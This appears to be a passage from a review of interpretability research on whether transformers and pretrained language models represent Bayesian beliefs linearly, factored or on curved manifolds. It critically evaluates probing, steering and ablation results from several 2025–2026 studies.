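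A control network shows how much of the fit depends on the ring. Its training documents used the same eight directions and the same probability of staying in a state, but the chain jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability. This control reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52 per cent on the ring documents. Most of the student's fit therefore requires only recognising the eight directions and remembering them for a while, and at most the remaining 0.08 of R² could come from knowing which state tends to follow which.

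Jerpelea checked this by looking only at tokens before the chain's first move. Knowing the ring barely helps there, and it helps at all only because a reader can't be sure that the chain hasn't moved. The student and the control did equally well on those tokens. So the gap isn't because the student recognises the directions better or trained on documents like those in the test.

The gap is still weak evidence for Bayesian updating. Old evidence lasts longer in the ring because a chain that can only move to a neighbour stays in the same region for some time. Without new evidence, a preference for one side of the ring takes 47 tokens to halve, compared with 12 for any preference in the control's process. A network could use this by giving older tokens more weight and counting evidence for a state as weaker evidence for its neighbours, as the constrained update does. The gap also comes from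 only one network of each kind, and Jerpelea ran no causal experiments.

The student and the control differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, again using only tokens before the first move so that traces of the previous state couldn't create a ring, and looked for a plane in which the eight averages form a circle. In the student, a circle in the true order explained 38 per cent of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The true order did not stand out in the control or in a network trained on unsteered text. The effect is modest, because the average over all orders is already 29 per cent. That average is always 2/7, since eight points vary in seven dimensions and the circle uses two of them.

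Jerpelea treats this arrangement as separate from the geometry of beliefs, but it may follow from that geometry. A reader who thinks that state 3 is active should also give some probability to states 2 and 4, in case the chain has just moved. If the network stores such beliefs linearly, its average activation for state 3 will shift towards those for states 2 and 4, even before the first move. To test whether anything else arranges the states in a ring, one could subtract the part of the activations that the belief predicts and look for the circle again.

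### Inference problems with a known answer

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* uses a flight-recommendation task that also has an exact posterior. In each of five rounds, a user picks one of three flights, and the model must infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. The study compares the original Gemma-2 9B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the users' actual choices.

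| Model | Agreement with the Bayesian recommendation | Error of the decoded belief after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | near chance (33 per cent) | no belief found |
| Trained on the users' choices | 69 per cent | 0.40 |
| Trained on the Bayesian recommendations | 84 per cent | 0.25 |

The errors are relative entropies, so lower is better. General pretraining did not produce a decodable belief in this task, but fine-tuning did, even when the user's choice was the only training signal. However, the quality of the decoded belief in a given conversation did not predict how close the model's choice probabilities were to the Bayesian ones.

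The task could also provide evidence about whether the model factors its belief, but the probes don't settle the question. They read out a separate distribution for each of the four preferences, which takes 16 free numbers. With five possible values per preference, a joint belief could need up to 624. A choice between flights depends on all four preferences together, so it creates correlations between them, as the "equal" token does for the two coins. Probes for the separate distributions would give much the same results whether the model stored those correlations or discarded them.

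In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave five pretrained models a simpler problem. Each prompt lists up to eight words labelled positive or negative, then asks about another word. The Bayesian benchmark treats the labels as noisy evidence about an unknown share of positive words, starting from a uniform prior. In four of the models, the first principal component of the last layer's activity correlated with the benchmark's uncertainty at between 0.65 and 0.80. In the fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the keys and values that attention uses, the correlation was 0.03.

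The models' predictions were less impressive. The average gap between their uncertainty and the benchmark's ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If the benchmark is the entropy of a two-way prediction, which can't exceed 1 bit, a predictor that ignored the examples and always gave even odds would do better than all of them, with an average error of at most 0.20 bits even if all the labels in every prompt agreed.

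The result of one control also counts against the Bayesian interpretation. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels among the words, the orderly movement along the first component disappeared or reversed. They take this as a sign that the models respond to evidence, because shuffling destroys that evidence. But in their formula, the posterior depends only on the numbers of positive and negative labels, which shuffling doesn't change, so a predictor that followed the formula would have behaved as before. The models were probably responding to whether the labels suited the words.

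The same paper tests more natural prompts, taken from sources such as encyclopedia articles, news, fiction and code. It doesn't claim to know the correct posterior for these prompts, so it compares the models' activity with the entropy of their own next-token predictions. For three models on mixed prompts, the correlation between this entropy and the first component of the activity was between 0.32 and 0.59 in absolute value. This falls far short of showing that the models represent a belief, because different beliefs can have the same entropy. For example, the Mess3 beliefs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) have the same entropy but favour different tokens, so a network that kept only the entropy couldn't predict which token comes next.

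Agarwal and colleagues also report that restricting the prompts to mathematics makes the geometry closer to one-dimensional, as in their small purpose-trained networks, but the evidence is uneven. In one part of the paper, the first component's share of the variance in Pythia-410M falls from 79.6 to 58.0 per cent under the restriction, while in another it rises from between 12 and 25 per cent to 81 per cent.

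Agarwal and colleagues got a clearer result from a causal test, in which they removed the uncertainty direction from five layers of Pythia-410M. The direction's correlation with the model's uncertainty dropped from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of the model's uncertainty changed by less than 1 per cent. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but is not where it happens.

### Beliefs on curved surfaces

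In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be compared directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities were close to that distribution.

The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, and separately varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with a mean of 500. In each case the average activations lay along a smooth curve. A probe that distinguished means of 300 and 350 worked less well on other pairs of neighbouring means, and it did worse the further those pairs were from the original one, so no single direction in the network represents a higher mean.

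Sarfati and colleagues took activations for a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards the average activations for a mean of 700. By the time the output's mean reached 500, its spread was much too wide. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

Linear storage of beliefs predicts a curve of this kind, even though the curve seems at first to contradict the picture of beliefs in flat subspaces. Under linear storage, the point halfway between the beliefs for 300 and 700 represents an even mixture of the two distributions, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. The normal distribution centred on 500 is a different point, off the straight line. The beliefs for different means must therefore form a curve, and an edit that moves along the straight line between two of them should widen the output distribution.

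The result is harder to interpret because the researchers edited the last layer, where moving the activations halfway roughly averages the output scores. If the scores were exact log-probabilities, averaging those for 300 and 700 would give exactly the normal distribution centred on 500, with no extra spread. The widening therefore also suggests that some scores are inaccurate. The tails are a likely place for these errors, since 700 is four standard deviations from 300 and training does little to correct the scores of such improbable numbers. Repeating the edit at an earlier layer and checking whether the output has one peak or two would help distinguish the explanations.

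Sarfati and colleagues tried to combine the two curves by adding the shift for the mean to the shift for the standard deviation to predict the activations for new pairs of values. The predictions were clearly wrong. This is the more direct challenge to factoring, because adding the shifts would have worked if the two quantities had separate subspaces.

But the theory of Shai and colleagues predicts separate orthogonal subspaces only for conditionally independent factors, and the mean and the standard deviation aren't conditionally independent. The probability of a number x depends on them through (x − mean)²/(standard deviation)², which doesn't split into a part for each. A number far from the estimated mean could be evidence of a different mean or of a large standard deviation, so the exact posterior links the two. The experiment therefore leaves the prediction untested, though it does show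 that a pretrained model doesn't separate every quantity that a researcher can name separately.

It also provides little evidence about how the network represents uncertainty. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the remaining uncertainty about the mean is only about 10. The network's representation at that point is close to a definite estimate, and it may be just the next-number prediction, since different means give different predictions.

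Sudden changes are more informative. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean soon followed. Its predicted spread widened, then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An ideal observer that assumes the source never changes would adapt much more slowly, and would still predict a mean of 336 after 100 of the new numbers. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model isn't an ideal Bayesian observer "under standard assumptions". As with the martingale test, this conclusion depends on assuming a fixed source. A Bayesian predictor that allows for change would also adapt quickly and temporarily widen its predicted spread. In a sequence with repeated switches, the model adapted faster to the later ones, as such a predictor would after learning that switches are common.

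### Two variables in the same text

The closest thing to a test of factoring in pretrained models is *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, October 2026). Zhang and Marin-Llobet wrote documents of 48 very short sentences, such as "The lamp is bright." The language alternated between English and German every three sentences, and the topic alternated between house and field every four. Each document started at random points in the two cycles. To predict the next switch, a reader must keep two counts, the number of sentences since the language last changed and the number since the topic last changed.

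The researchers took activations from halfway through the layers of ten pretrained models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each timer, they averaged the activations for its values 0, 1 and 2, which gave three points that define a plane. They then removed one plane from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and tested it on other documents. The table gives the average accuracy; random guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

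| Timer | Nothing removed | Its own plane removed | The other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7 per cent | 42.6 per cent | 88.8 per cent |
| Topic | 48.6 per cent | 39.9 per cent | 48.1 per cent |

In all ten models, removing a timer's own plane caused most of the damage. The pattern was similar when the gaps between switches varied at random, and in real dialogues. In the dialogues, one timer counted utterances since a common type of speech act last occurred, and the other counted utterances since the last emotional remark. Removing the other timer's plane there caused about an eighth as much damage as removing a timer's own.

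The planes were not orthogonal, however. The smallest angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 degrees for unrelated planes in the same space, and each plane also contained some information about the other timer. In the five-factor networks of Shai and colleagues, by contrast, training increased the angles between the planes.

The removal test can't detect this kind of overlap. If a direction lies at 54 degrees to a plane, removing the plane leaves 81 per cent of the direction's length, and a newly trained probe can scale up the rest. The test shows that neither timer depends on the other's plane, which is weaker than orthogonality.

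Much of the overlap seems to come from something the timers share. Zhang and Marin-Llobet compared timers for six kinds of event, including changes of punctuation and of speaker. A single plane fitted to all of them recovered 78.5 per cent of the information in the separate planes. The models may therefore have a general representation of how long ago something changed, with smaller adjustments for the kind of change. Such a representation would not have helped in the five-factor experiments, because an old token from one factor gives no information about another factor.

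In a second test, Zhang and Marin-Llobet checked whether the two timers combine by addition. Each timer has three values, so there are nine combinations, and their average activations can vary in eight dimensions. Two dimensions belong to each timer alone, and the other four belong to products of the timers' deviations, which they call the interaction. A factored representation has no interaction. In a joint representation with a separate direction for every combination, the interaction would account for four of the eight dimensions, or 50 per cent of the variance. The measured share was 10.1 per cent, and sampling noise would produce about 5 per cent even in a perfectly additive representation.

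The faintness of the topic timer weakens what otherwise looks like strong support for factoring. The interaction is a product of the two timers' signals, so it is weak if either signal is weak. If we roughly estimate the strength of each signal from the accuracy of its probe, a joint representation would have an interaction of only about 9 per cent before noise. The measured excess of about 5 points lies between this and zero. The test would be much more decisive if the topic timer were as clear as the language timer.

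The models used the schedule. At the same distance from the last switch, the log-odds they assigned to a change of language were 1.8 to 4.1 higher when one was due. The researchers then shifted the activations at the end of a sentence from language value 1 to value 2. Across all such shifts, for both timers, a probe read the new value 94 per cent of the time. Yet the language shift changed the log-odds of a switch by less than 0.03 in every model, and a shift of the same size along the topic timer's plane had just as much effect. However, the researchers edited the activations at only one layer and one position, and left the earlier sentences in place. Li and colleagues had to replace a belief at every layer and position to change a transformer's later predictions, so this result doesn't show that the models don't use the timers.

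Even a clean result would have shown only counting, because the language changes are visible in the text. The timer therefore has a definite value, and a model can find it by comparing the last few sentences, without computing a posterior. One could test factored belief updating in text by using Jerpelea's method to plant two hidden chains, which Jerpelea suggests as a next step. With two eight-state rings, a joint belief would need 63 dimensions and separate beliefs would need 14 in total, and a network as wide as Jerpelea's would have room for either. The exact belief would factor only if the two chains' sets of directions affected the writing model's token probabilities independently.

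### Stories without a correct answer

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short computer-generated stories. After each sentence, they asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They did the same for six genres and six unrelated concepts. In one story, a boy falls into a hole and finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave. The happiness rating falls and the sadness rating rises, then both reverse when he frees them.

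Linear probes predicted these ratings from the activations at the end of each sentence, before any question about emotions appeared in the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for the unconnected concepts. When the researchers reduced the ratings to a few dimensions, the arrangement of the six emotions was very similar to the one psychologists have found in people's ratings, where the main dimensions are how pleasant and how intense an emotion is.

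Bigelow and colleagues describe a story as a path through a space of beliefs. However, the ratings are hard to interpret as beliefs, because a 5 for sadness might mean that the model is certain the story is moderately sad, or that it can't tell whether the story is sad at all. The correct belief after each sentence is also unknown, so the study can't test whether beliefs change by the amount Bayes' rule requires. It does show that information about the story's mood is present and changes sensibly.

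The paper defines a belief state as a joint distribution over all the attributes of a story, but it builds the space of beliefs from a separate distribution for each attribute. These are equivalent only if the attributes are independent. The experiments suggest that emotions, at least, are not. Adding a direction for sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and the distances between emotions partly predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.65. This could mean that the model stores a few underlying dimensions, such as pleasantness, and computes the ratings from them. However, sad stories are less happy on average, so even a model with perfectly accurate beliefs should show some of the same links.

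When the researchers steered with a probe's direction at a single layer, the rest of the network undid the edit within a few layers, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, and the ratings didn't change. The effect lasted when they steered at seven layers in a row.

### Searching for beliefs without labels

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B without using labels. A belief about three hidden states should form a triangle in the activations, whatever the states are. Levinson sorted the 16,384 directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer into groups that span a common subspace, then looked for groups whose activity fits a triangle or a tetrahedron. This selection gave 13 candidates, compared with three from random groups of directions.

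A triangle can arise without any belief, for example if three unrelated directions are each active in different contexts. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicts the next token's probabilities better than the group's best single direction does. Five of the 13 candidates passed near the corners or in the interior, and two passed in both regions.

A table caption in the paper states that one of the random groups passed the test in the interior, but the main text says that none did. The rows of the table agree with the text, since the triangle did worse in the interior than the best single direction for every token tested in all three groups. The caption therefore appears to be a mistake.

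Even so, three random groups are too few for a firm comparison. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, and five of the 16 passed, all three random groups would still fail 29 per cent of the time. The test also favours the triangle, because it compares a position in the triangle, which summarises up to 26 directions, with a single direction. A combination of several useful directions will often predict better than the best of them, whether or not it represents a belief. It would be fairer to compare the triangle with an equally large set of ordinary directions, or with principal components of the same group.

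Levinson also steered the model towards the corners of the triangles and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The eight candidates with recognisable corners scored between 0.118 and 0.419. The random groups scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358, so the steering scores hardly distinguish the candidates from the random groups.

One candidate passed the prediction test and responded to steering, with the highest score of all. Its corners seem to correspond to the third person, the first person and the second person. But the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text, so the evidence supports only a line between the other two corners. Position in the triangle also helped prediction only near the corners. In the interior, where the reader is undecided and a belief should matter most, it predicted nothing (an average R² of −0.003, against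 0.093 for the best single direction).

Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five factors of the kind Shai and colleagues used. Without supervision, the method found a group of directions for each factor, which predicted the belief state for that factor with an R² between 0.31 and 0.89. The method can therefore find factored beliefs when they exist, though not always accurately.

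In that small network, the principal components that best showed one factor often also separated the tokens of another, which Levinson describes as entanglement. This can happen even when the factors occupy orthogonal planes, because PCA can return directions that mix the planes if their variances are similar. Measuring the angles between subspaces fitted to each factor's known belief would show whether the factors share a subspace in the small network. This test isn't possible in Gemma, because its factors are unknown.
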